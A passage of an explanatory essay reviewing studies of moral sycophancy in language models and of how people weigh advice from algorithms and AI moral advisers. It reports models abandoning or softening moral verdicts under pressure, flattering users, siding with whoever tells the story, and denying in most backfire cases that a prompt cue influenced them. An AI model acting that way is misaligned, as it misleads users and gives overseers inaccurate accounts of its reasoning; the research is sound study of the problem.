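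Wang and Koch checked whether more distant positions had attracted worse arguments. They had a model rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness and clarity without giving it the distance. Controlling for these ratings, along with length and tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by at most 19%.

They also repeated the experiment with four models and 17 factual questions, and found no consistent effect of distance. Qwen-3.7-Max's answers didn't change at all. They conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgment, but acknowledge that 17 factual questions are few compared with 78 dilemmas. They kept only questions that all four models already answered correctly with at least 70% probability, so they compared open moral questions with settled facts. Disputed factual questions, such as whether a historical figure ordered a particular killing, would have made a fairer test.

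### One against three

A user can also report that others disagree: "My sister, our priest and another chatbot all say it's wrong." Wang and Koch's remaining study comes closest to testing this. A model judged a dilemma, read arguments from three other copies of itself, and then judged the dilemma again. The researchers had assigned each copy to support or oppose the model's first answer. They used seven models, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because sampling it at every turn cost too much.

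When all three copies opposed the original answer, the five more capable models conformed in 41.5% of trials and the two less capable ones, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, in 91.5%. A model conformed if the probability of its original answer ended below 50%. The less capable models lost confidence steadily with each additional opponent. The more capable ones kept their original answer against two opponents and one supporter, and some conformed only when all three copies opposed them.

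Results varied widely within the more capable group. Under unanimous opposition, GPT-5.4's original answer lost 38 percentage points of probability, about as much as Phi-4's (36) and Qwen-2.5's (39), while GPT-5.4-mini's gained 25 points. Wang and Koch note that the less capable group contains only two models and that capability is confounded with recency in their sample. They measured probabilities and repeated samples on a scale, and a model that holds its position on those measures might still soften it in conversation.

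It is also hard to say how much of this yielding was a fault, because a model opposed by all three copies read three arguments against its judgment and none for it. The number of people who disagree can also be evidence if they reached their views independently, but three copies of one model are hardly independent. One result is hard to defend on any account, which is that GPT-4o, Qwen-3.7-Max and GPT-5.4-mini gained more confidence when one copy supported them and two opposed them than when all three supported them. People in classic conformity experiments also resisted a majority better when they had a single ally, but two opposing arguments don't justify an increase in confidence.

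### Siding with whoever tells the story

A model can favour the user before anyone challenges its judgment. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested this with 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers other users had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother after her mother told her "you know nothing", and the mother asks whether she was wrong to say that. GPT-4o judged neither of them at fault, while Gemini 1.5 Flash blamed only the mother.

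On average, the eleven models cleared both sides 48% of the time. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-3-8B, with no consistent relation to model size. These models are now old. A small follow-up, Alexis Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found a lower rate in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering.

Cheng and colleagues treat clearing both sides as proof that a model has no consistent moral stance, which is probably too strong. People who have behaved badly tend to leave out the worst of it, and if the retold stories do the same, a model that judges each account as written could clear both narrators without flattering either. Still, the test is useful for the promise. If the chatbot tells the user that the move is permissible, and tells a sister who opposes it that she is right to hold the user to their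 word, its verdict depends on who is asking.

The same researchers looked for a cause in the data that developers use to train models on people's preferences. In advice conversations, 38% of the preferred answers offered the user emotional validation, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred answers were also slightly more likely to avoid direct guidance. The differences are small, but specific evidence like this gives an origin challenge some force.

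### Several behaviours under one name

Researchers call all of these behaviours sycophancy, which makes it hard to say which models have the problem. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that the SycEval benchmark ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranked Gemini the least. SycEval tests whether a model abandons a factual answer when a user disputes it. ELEPHANT covers emotional validation, vagueness and acceptance of the user's assumptions, as well as the paired moral conflicts.

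Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model favours the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or subtly. All four combinations could occur in the care-home case. The chatbot could say that the move is wrong after all, keep its verdict but stop mentioning the considerations that support it, praise the user's devotion, or avoid saying anything that might hurt. A test that records only verdicts would detect only the reversal.

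In a survey of 106 experts, Ye and colleagues found that 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed widely about which behaviours count. On a scale from −3 to +3, they gave unwarranted praise an average of 1.74 and language conveying deference to the user only 0.21. Many of them might therefore consider a reply like "You're right, I'm only a language model" harmless, although a model can abandon its moral judgment with that reply.

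Some measures of sycophancy err in the other direction by counting kindness as a fault. *FIGS* (2026) makes this criticism of the scores ELEPHANT gives to single replies, but not of its paired moral test. Cold replies written to minimise those scores were rated free of sycophancy, but most failed a separate check of whether the model had acknowledged the user's feelings to an appropriate degree. A chatbot can tell the user that the decision is painful and still say that the move is permissible.

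### Attacking the adviser instead of the advice

Nearly all these experiments press a contrary view on the model or invite it to take the user's side. No published study seems to have measured how a model's moral verdict changes when the user does neither and only questions its standing, as in "You're a program, what would you know?" The closest is *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which tests several kinds of disagreement on questions about health, law, science, history and politics. Some of the objections attack the model's competence, such as "You are not qualified to give that advice." The researchers score whether the model keeps ownership of its answer or defers to the user, and they separate apologies that keep the original claim from apologies that drop it. These questions differ from moral ones because a model challenged on whether voting is compulsory in Australia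 can cite the law, whereas it has nothing comparable to cite on whether a promise still binds.

The other experiments suggest that a bare challenge is less likely to make a model reverse its verdict than to make it lose confidence or retreat into "only you can decide", because the challenge offers no alternative verdict to adopt. Wang and Koch found that confidence can fall without the opposing view gaining much. When GPT-5.4 read an argument for a position five steps away from its original answer, that answer lost about 25 percentage points of probability, and the position argued for gained less than one. A bare challenge, which contains no argument, might lower confidence less.

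Someone who questions the model's fitness immediately after hearing "permissible" also probably disliked the answer, and a model may respond as though they had said so. In that case, a rough guide to how often its verdict would change is how often newer models adopted a user's stated position, which was in 11% to 18% of trials. The guide is rough because the models in those trials answered on a scale and the user said nothing hostile.

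Remarks about what a good AI would do can have much larger effects. Blandfort and colleagues found their most extreme case on a stereotype question about older people. DeepSeek without reasoning chose one of the two groups 47% of the time. Adding a sentence that said "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour one side or the other changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on the side named. Unlike a bare challenge, the sentence specified an answer, but the result shows that a model's choice can depend heavily on what a user tells it about its role.

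Pushback is also associated with more sycophancy in real conversations, though the cause is less certain. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 18% of personal-guidance conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. By topic, the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Pushback included criticism of Claude's initial assessment, but Anthropic did not separate attacks on Claude's fitness to advise from disagreement with its advice. Difficult conversations may also produce both more pushback and more sycophancy. In the stress test with older conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 behaved sycophantically about half as often on relationships as Opus 4.6 had, but Anthropic doesn't attribute the drop to any one part of the training because so much changes between models.

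On this evidence, a recent model will probably keep its verdict most of the time when a user challenges it without giving a reason. It is more likely to weaken the verdict than to reverse it, and the user may not notice the change because a weakened verdict can look like modesty.

### Resisting legitimate correction

Developers can train models to give way less often, but a model that holds its ground against every challenge is no better an adviser than one that gives way. If told that the mother knew about the danger at night, it would just repeat that she was only afraid of neglect. Wang and Koch warn that a view far from the model's own isn't necessarily mistaken, and that a model that discounts a view because of that distance may be rejecting a legitimate correction.

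They also found some direct evidence of stubbornness. After a model had adopted a planted position, they gave it an argument for its original answer. Seven of the eight models each kept between 26% and 47% of the adopted positions, and Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. The prompt repeated the planted position next to the argument, which may have made the models more likely to keep it. Even so, a chatbot that has been persuaded to answer "wrong" may keep defending that answer after the user gives it a good reason to return to "permissible".

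Pressure can also push a model's answers in the opposite direction from the one intended, which Blandfort and colleagues call a backfire. Backfires accounted for 17.7% of the significant effects in the rescue choices and 10.5% in the stereotype questions, but only 0.2% in everyday dilemmas. The models' reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination, as if they were correcting for an attempt to bias them. When a model already favored one side in the rescue choices, pushing it toward the other side backfired twice as often as pushing it further toward the side it favored.

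Models may also be unable to report what influenced their answers. Blandfort and colleagues asked models afterwards whether anything in the prompt had influenced them. In 78% of backfires, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. A user who asks "Did you change your answer because I objected?" therefore can't rely on the reply.

Simple instructions don't solve the problem. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models stopped reassuring people even when reassurance was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't help the models tell the cases apart, because they tended to apply the instruction almost everywhere or almost nowhere.

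A change of verdict isn't always a failure. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that nearly all of 22 models changed their moral preferences when the researchers varied features of a dilemma that also affect human judgment. Some of those features may be morally relevant. By contrast, *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that inducing an emotion could reverse up to 20% of yes/no moral judgments, with smaller effects in more capable models. A user's distress about the promise may affect how the chatbot should speak to them, and sometimes what they should do, but it doesn't determine what they owe their mother.

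Anthropic gives an example of a model handling pushback well. A user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer back and forth when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 took account of what the user had told it without simply agreeing. It said the messages themselves weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

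The care-home user might put a challenge and a reason in the same message: "You're a program, and she knew about the nights when she made me promise." The model has to ignore the remark about programs and take the fact about the mother seriously. A model trained to treat every hostile message as pressure could miss that fact, while one trained to placate annoyed users could change its verdict just because the user is annoyed.

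## How people weigh advice from algorithms

Even when a chatbot responds well to a challenge, the user may still follow its verdict too readily or ignore it altogether. Psychologists mostly study how people use advice by asking questions with checkable answers, such as a stranger's weight or next week's music chart. People are especially resistant to moral advice from a machine, but researchers use the same methods to study it.

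### The standard experiment

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person moves:

(final − first) / (advice − first)

Someone who starts at 40, hears 80 and ends at 60 gives the advice a weight of (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. People occasionally move away from the advice or overshoot it, and researchers usually count those cases as 0 and 1, respectively. The formula gives no result when the advice matches the first answer, although agreement can make a person more confident. For a verdict such as "permissible", a researcher can ask for a rating from 0 to 100 or count how many people switch.

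People generally move too little toward the advice they receive. When the adviser is one randomly chosen person, the most accurate policy is usually to average the two answers, which gives the advice a weight of 50%. People actually move about 30% to 35% of the way, according to research reviewed in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. It found an average weight of 32% when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. A user who doubts a chatbot may therefore still be giving its advice a good deal of weight.

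### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) presents the best-known evidence that people reject algorithms. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well real MBA students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Before the main task, some participants made 15 forecasts and learned the true results, some saw the model's forecasts with the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

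People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The pattern held when participants chose between the model and another person, and when they forecast airline traffic, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet as a group they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform.

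Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance *algorithm aversion*, and high expectations may contribute to it. In one study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 US states exactly right, but it got 6. They also expected people to get 17 right, but people got about 2, so disappointment alone probably can't explain why participants lost confidence only in the model.

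Logg and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. The estimate was an average of other people's guesses, so the researchers could honestly attribute it to people or to an algorithm.

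| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' places in next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

They named this preference *algorithm appreciation*. When 119 researchers predicted the results of the dating experiment, they instead expected human advice to carry more weight, by an average of 14 percentage points.

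The two sets of results are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in the 2015 studies who hadn't seen the model make forecasts chose it more often than they chose a human. Dietvorst and colleagues had shown how people react after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, but later writers often cited them as showing a general dislike of algorithms. People's appreciation of algorithms weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who make forecasts regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

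Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, reviewed 120 articles and concluded that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisers more than against human ones. That could make the track-record challenge especially damaging to a chatbot. But the forecasters in the 2015 studies learned the right answer after every forecast, whereas nobody tells the care-home user whether the verdict on the promise was right. Users are more likely to lose confidence over something they can see, such as the chatbot reversing its answer from one day to the next.

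### What decides which pattern appears

In recent reviews, researchers have tried to explain the mixed results by the kind of task. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a fairly small difference, when they thought it more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for a response tailored to the individual. When either condition failed, they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of forecasting a product's sales, where people prefer AI. They are reluctant to rely on it to diagnose skin cancer, even where it does as well as a doctor, because they want someone to consider their own case.

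People's preferences also depend on whether they have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that compared studies where people decided whether to take advice with studies where they only evaluated it. People generally preferred human advice when making a decision, but showed no significant preference when evaluating. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Qin and colleagues similarly found that appreciation of AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour.

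These findings suggest that a chatbot would have difficulty persuading the care-home user, because the decision is personal, the user has to act on it, and they probably have a view of their own. But the reviews cover many kinds of machine, and some of the evidence is old. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants and found only a mild average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that consumers' resistance is changing quickly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

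Experiments show that people can give a lot of weight to advice from language models. In Fu and Hanaki's *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024), students judged how much of a news article a human had written, and relied more on advice from ChatGPT than on advice from their peers. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg's *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026) tested advice that could cost people money. Participants chose between two providers of the same imaginary index fund. One provider's fees left the investor better off whatever the market did, but this was hard to work out. A chatbot promoting the better provider raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote the worse provider, that share fell by 29.3 points.

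Some participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank, which had a financial interest in their choice. This chatbot influenced them about as much as the neutral one did. Human advisers working for a commission were less persuasive, whichever provider they promoted. These results suggest that knowing about a chatbot's conflict of interest may not protect users. Someone who questions a model's interests unprompted may be more guarded than someone who reads a disclosure, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that suspicion alone will make them rely less on the advice.

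In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and as more rational and convincing. But the differences in donations were not statistically significant. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

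One likely reason is that the chatbot's advice hardly differed from the humans'. When advisers suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. When asked directly, the same model gave the full £97 to charity 20 times out of 20, so it seems to have adjusted its advice to the people it was talking to. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how far people would have followed unwelcome advice from a chatbot.

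The type of question may also explain why the fund advice had such large effects. Few people have a firm opinion about two fee schedules, but most have some idea of how much they want to give away. In the donation study, participants' first answers strongly predicted their final ones. A question about a promise to one's mother is closer to the donation question. But it may include unfamiliar parts, such as what good dementia care involves, on which the user has no prior opinion and the chatbot could have much more influence.

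Measuring only trust is a problem because people's trust in an AI system can differ from their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Differences in reported reliance therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations.

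### Trust that matches the adviser

High trust is good only if the adviser deserves it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and it can differ from trust, as when a person has no time to use a system they trust. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

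People can also trust an adviser the right amount for one function and too much or too little for another. The cadet who found the robot "useful for intel" but didn't trust its advice judged the two functions separately. A care-home user might reasonably trust a chatbot's description of dementia more than its judgment about promises, or its judgment about ordinary promises more than about this one.

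Researchers test whether people rely on an adviser appropriately by looking at cases where the person and the adviser first disagree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. They are the share of people who switch to the adviser's answer when it is right and they were wrong, and the share who keep their own answer when they were right and the adviser is wrong. Cases where both start with the same answer don't count, because a person who agrees from the start may not be relying on the adviser at all.

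Suppose a user disagrees with an adviser on 200 yes/no questions. The adviser is right about 100 of them and the user is right about the other 100. These invented figures show what different habits would produce:

| User's habit | Switches when adviser is right (of 100) | Holds when adviser is wrong (of 100) | Final answers correct (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the adviser | 100 | 0 | 100 |
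| Never follows the adviser | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trusts the adviser fairly readily | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Has become more suspicious | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Checks the reasons carefully | 75 | 70 | 145 |

The suspicious user rejects more bad advice than the trusting one but also rejects more good advice, so both get the same number of answers right. Only the user who checks the reasons has become better at telling good advice from bad. Adding the share of good advice a user accepts to the share of bad advice they reject gives a measure of this ability. The total is 1 for a user who follows good and bad advice equally often (0.7 plus 0.3, for example), 1.1 for the trusting and suspicious users, and 1.45 for the careful one. A chatbot that responds to a challenge by making the user more wary, or by winning back their trust, may leave that total unchanged.

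A person who is poor at spotting mistakes can do worse by second-guessing a good adviser than by following it, at least on questions where getting the right answer is all that matters. If the adviser were right in 150 of the 200 disagreements, the trusting user in the table would end with 125 correct answers (70% of 150 plus 40% of 50), while someone who always followed the adviser would have 150.

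Explanations may help people check advice, but they can also make bad advice more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad. A chatbot that responds to a challenge by giving its reasons could have the same problem, unless the user can check those reasons against something they know.

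Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found more promising results in some studies that made people stop and think before accepting advice, or gave them a second opinion. Most of the 22 used lay participants, often on tasks that had little to do with their expertise or interests, so it is uncertain how well the findings apply to a decision about a parent.

### Contested questions have no answer key

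Both shares depend on knowing whether the adviser or the user was right in each disagreement, which researchers can't establish on a contested moral question. They can still calculate the weight of advice, which requires only the advice and the user's answers before and after it, but this doesn't show whether changing the answer was wise. If a user goes from "wrong" to "permissible" after reading the chatbot's argument, whether they corrected a mistake or made one depends on one's view of promises.

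Giving different people opposite advice avoids part of the problem. Suppose 100 people think the move to the care home is wrong and receive advice in favour of it, while another 100 think it permissible and receive advice against it. If 40 people in each group switch, then whichever verdict is right, 40% of those who started out mistaken switched to it and 60% of those who started out right kept it. These shares add up to 1, so as a group these people showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. If 50 switched in the first group and 30 in the second, the total would be 1.2 if the move is permissible and 0.8 if it is wrong, and we couldn't tell which without knowing the right verdict. The method also assumes that one verdict is right for everybody, which fails if the answer depends on each person's values.

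Researchers could also plant a mistake in a part of the advice that has a right answer. The chatbot might make a false claim about dementia or leave out the possibility of a night carer, and the researchers could count how many users notice. That would measure how carefully people check the facts behind a verdict, but not how well they judge the moral argument based on those facts.

### Conversational style and false information

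Users who can't check an answer may judge it by how the chatbot talks. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this with 477 people. Participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each chose one question from a prepared set, received false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style, and rated the chatbot's credibility.

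The more conversational chatbot seemed more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Liao and Sundar found that the conversational style weakened people's assumption that machines lack human intuition and can't make subjective judgments. That assumption is close to the standing challenge, so a friendly manner might make users less inclined to raise the challenge without giving them any reason to drop it. A chatbot that becomes warmer when someone questions its fitness could therefore gain trust it hasn't earned.

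The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose to click one, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among those who clicked, and nearly half of participants did so when it was optional. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the button probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The experiment also involved only a single exchange and a credibility rating, and people might be more careful before acting on the advice. Still, a warning that users can ignore seems to do little. A similar button could help the care-home user check a claim about dementia, but there would be nothing to check the verdict against.

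### Apologies, denials and explanations

The best way to restore trust in an adviser may depend on whether people doubt its competence or its integrity. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed people a filmed job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Some viewers heard that the accountant hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that the error was deliberate. The accountant either apologised or denied responsibility. Apologies restored more trust when the accusation concerned competence, and denials restored more when it concerned integrity. One explanation is that people readily forgive a single lapse of competence but treat a single dishonest act as a sign of character, so admitting to one badly damages trust. But when evidence of guilt emerged later, people had more trust in those who had apologised than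 in those who had denied responsibility.

Machines may not benefit from denial in the same way. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then apologised, explained itself, promised to do better or denied responsibility. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects, and denials were consistently the least effective.

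The track-record challenge is mostly a doubt about competence, and the interest challenge is a doubt about integrity. A chatbot that has contradicted itself can acknowledge the mistake, and an apology may help. But it can't know that its maker's interests had no effect on its training, so flatly denying any effect would claim too much, even if the denial restored the user's trust. The experiments also start from a mistake or an accusation of one. A user who says only "You're a machine" hasn't pointed to one, and an apology might suggest that the verdict was wrong when nobody has given a reason to doubt it.

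Explanations might do more good when trust is low. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe plausible explanations without examining them closely, which encourages over-reliance. It therefore proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the theory that a wary user will be less likely to dismiss good advice and more likely to read the explanation critically. Someone who has just challenged a chatbot presumably has low trust in it.

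Giving people some control can also bring them back to an algorithm they have seen make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, their follow-up to the 2015 studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A chatbot could similarly invite the user to change a premise about their mother and see whether the verdict still follows. Relying more on the algorithm helped in the forecasting studies because it forecast better than the people using it, but nobody has established that chatbots are better than their users at answering contested moral questions.

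## How people weigh moral advice from a machine

The cadets with a robot adviser questioned whether it could judge right and wrong, but they changed their answers about as often as the cadets with a human one. Larger experiments have tested whether people are less influenced by moral advice when they trust the adviser less. Once people have read the advice, distrust seems to protect them very little. In the care-home case, the user's doubt would therefore probably give them little protection against a bad verdict, and a modest reply such as "I'm only a language model" would probably add little more.

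### Whom people would rather ask

Most people would rather take a moral question to a human. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, had it answer the same questions, and randomly split 642 people into three groups. People who read only the dilemmas preferred a human expert to an AI such as ChatGPT 72.6% of the time. Those who read both answers with the sources labelled chose Appiah's 53.2% of the time, and those who read them without labels chose his 46.3%.

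The fall from 72.6% to 53.2% could reflect a change in the question as well as good advice overcoming a prejudice. The people who saw only dilemmas said whom they would like to ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the comparison between labelled and unlabelled answers avoids the problem. In that comparison, preference for GPT-4 was about 7 percentage points lower when the answers were labelled. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after reading its answer. These were mostly less emotional questions, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, and Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do while GPT-4 was more abstract.

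Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found a similar mixture of distrust and approval. They showed 230 people yes/no moral judgments with short justifications, some written by people and some by versions of GPT-3.5. Participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones on emotionally charged dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar. But on every kind of question, they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written.

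Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. But these beliefs were participants' own guesses, which were right only 64% of the time for one version of the model and 71% for the other. Someone who disliked an answer may have concluded for that reason that a machine wrote it. The researchers themselves suggest that people may credit a human with judgments they find agreeable. Similarly, when a user challenges a chatbot straight after an unwelcome verdict, the suspicion may come from the disagreement.

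Distrust also depends on what the adviser recommends. The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* summarises research by Myers and Everett, who found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones even when the advice was identical. People were especially wary of utilitarian advice, which aims at the best overall outcome even if that means breaking a moral rule, whether it came from an AI or a human. They put more trust in advisers who kept to moral rules, particularly when the dilemma involved doing direct harm. The care-home chatbot based its argument on the purpose of the promise. If it had said that the move would produce the most well-being for everyone involved, the user would probably have trusted it less.

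None of this shows how far the advice changes people's minds. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) examined both trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI, but still tended to shift their moral judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was based on rules.

### The same words from a chatbot and a philosopher

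The simplest way to isolate the effect of distrust is to keep the advice the same and change its stated source. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, did this with 189 people in the UK and six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice urging either the selfish or the generous choice. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants believed it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale.

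People who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Whether the named adviser was a philosopher or ChatGPT made no significant difference to their answers. But they rated the philosopher's moral advice more reliable, at 57.6 out of 100 against 51.1 for ChatGPT's. They also found the philosopher more trustworthy, though only when he recommended generosity.

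This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the difference in perceived reliability was so small. If influence fell in proportion to perceived reliability, the chatbot would lose about 11% of a 14-point effect, or about 1.5 points. The margin of error on that comparison was around 11 points, so the study couldn't have detected such a loss. Participants also gave no answers before receiving the advice, so it's impossible to calculate a weight of advice or to tell whether the selfish advice, the generous advice or both moved them. Landes and colleagues did not preregister this study, but they did preregister the two that followed.

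Two older experiments found much larger effects with a more extreme dilemma. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022, soon after its release. When asked in slightly different words whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, ChatGPT sometimes argued for it and sometimes against, which gave the researchers opposing advice from the same source. Participants read one piece of this advice, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser, and then judged a dilemma. The study had 767 participants, according to *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, a summary by the German research institute bidt.

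The same researchers, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), ran a follow-up in May 2023 to find out whether the arguments in the advice were responsible for its effect. The study, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave some people the full advice and others only the sentence stating the recommendation. The researchers analysed answers from 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The table shows how many people in each experiment judged it right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others.

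| Experiment | Adviser | Argument given? | After advice to push | After advice not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Original | Moral adviser | Yes | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
| Follow-up | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Follow-up | Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Follow-up | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
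| Follow-up | Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

In the follow-up, Krügel and colleagues compared the advisers separately for each piece of advice, found no significant differences, and concluded that ChatGPT had about as much influence as the moral adviser. But the last column shows that ChatGPT's advice made less difference in all three comparisons, by 17, 14 and 5 points. Naming ChatGPT as the source may have reduced the advice's influence somewhat, though most of it remained.

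In other studies, participants gave a judgment first and then saw the opposing case. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgment in a dilemma about diverting a trolley after reading an AI's counterargument, and 37% did so in one about pushing someone off a footbridge. In a doctoral dissertation with four studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how much AI and human advisers changed people's moral decisions.

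### An adviser that had just talked nonsense

An adviser's name alone produces only mild distrust. In their second study, Landes and colleagues gave people a much better reason to distrust the adviser. They told 490 participants they were helping test an experimental system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave half of them useful advice and the other half advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily sessions of interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

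Participants first judged a dilemma about selling a laptop or a used car. They then asked AdviceAI two questions of their own, read its advice on another dilemma, and read its advice on the first one. This last advice was sensible for every participant, because the researchers had taken it from their earlier study. Participants then judged the first dilemma again.

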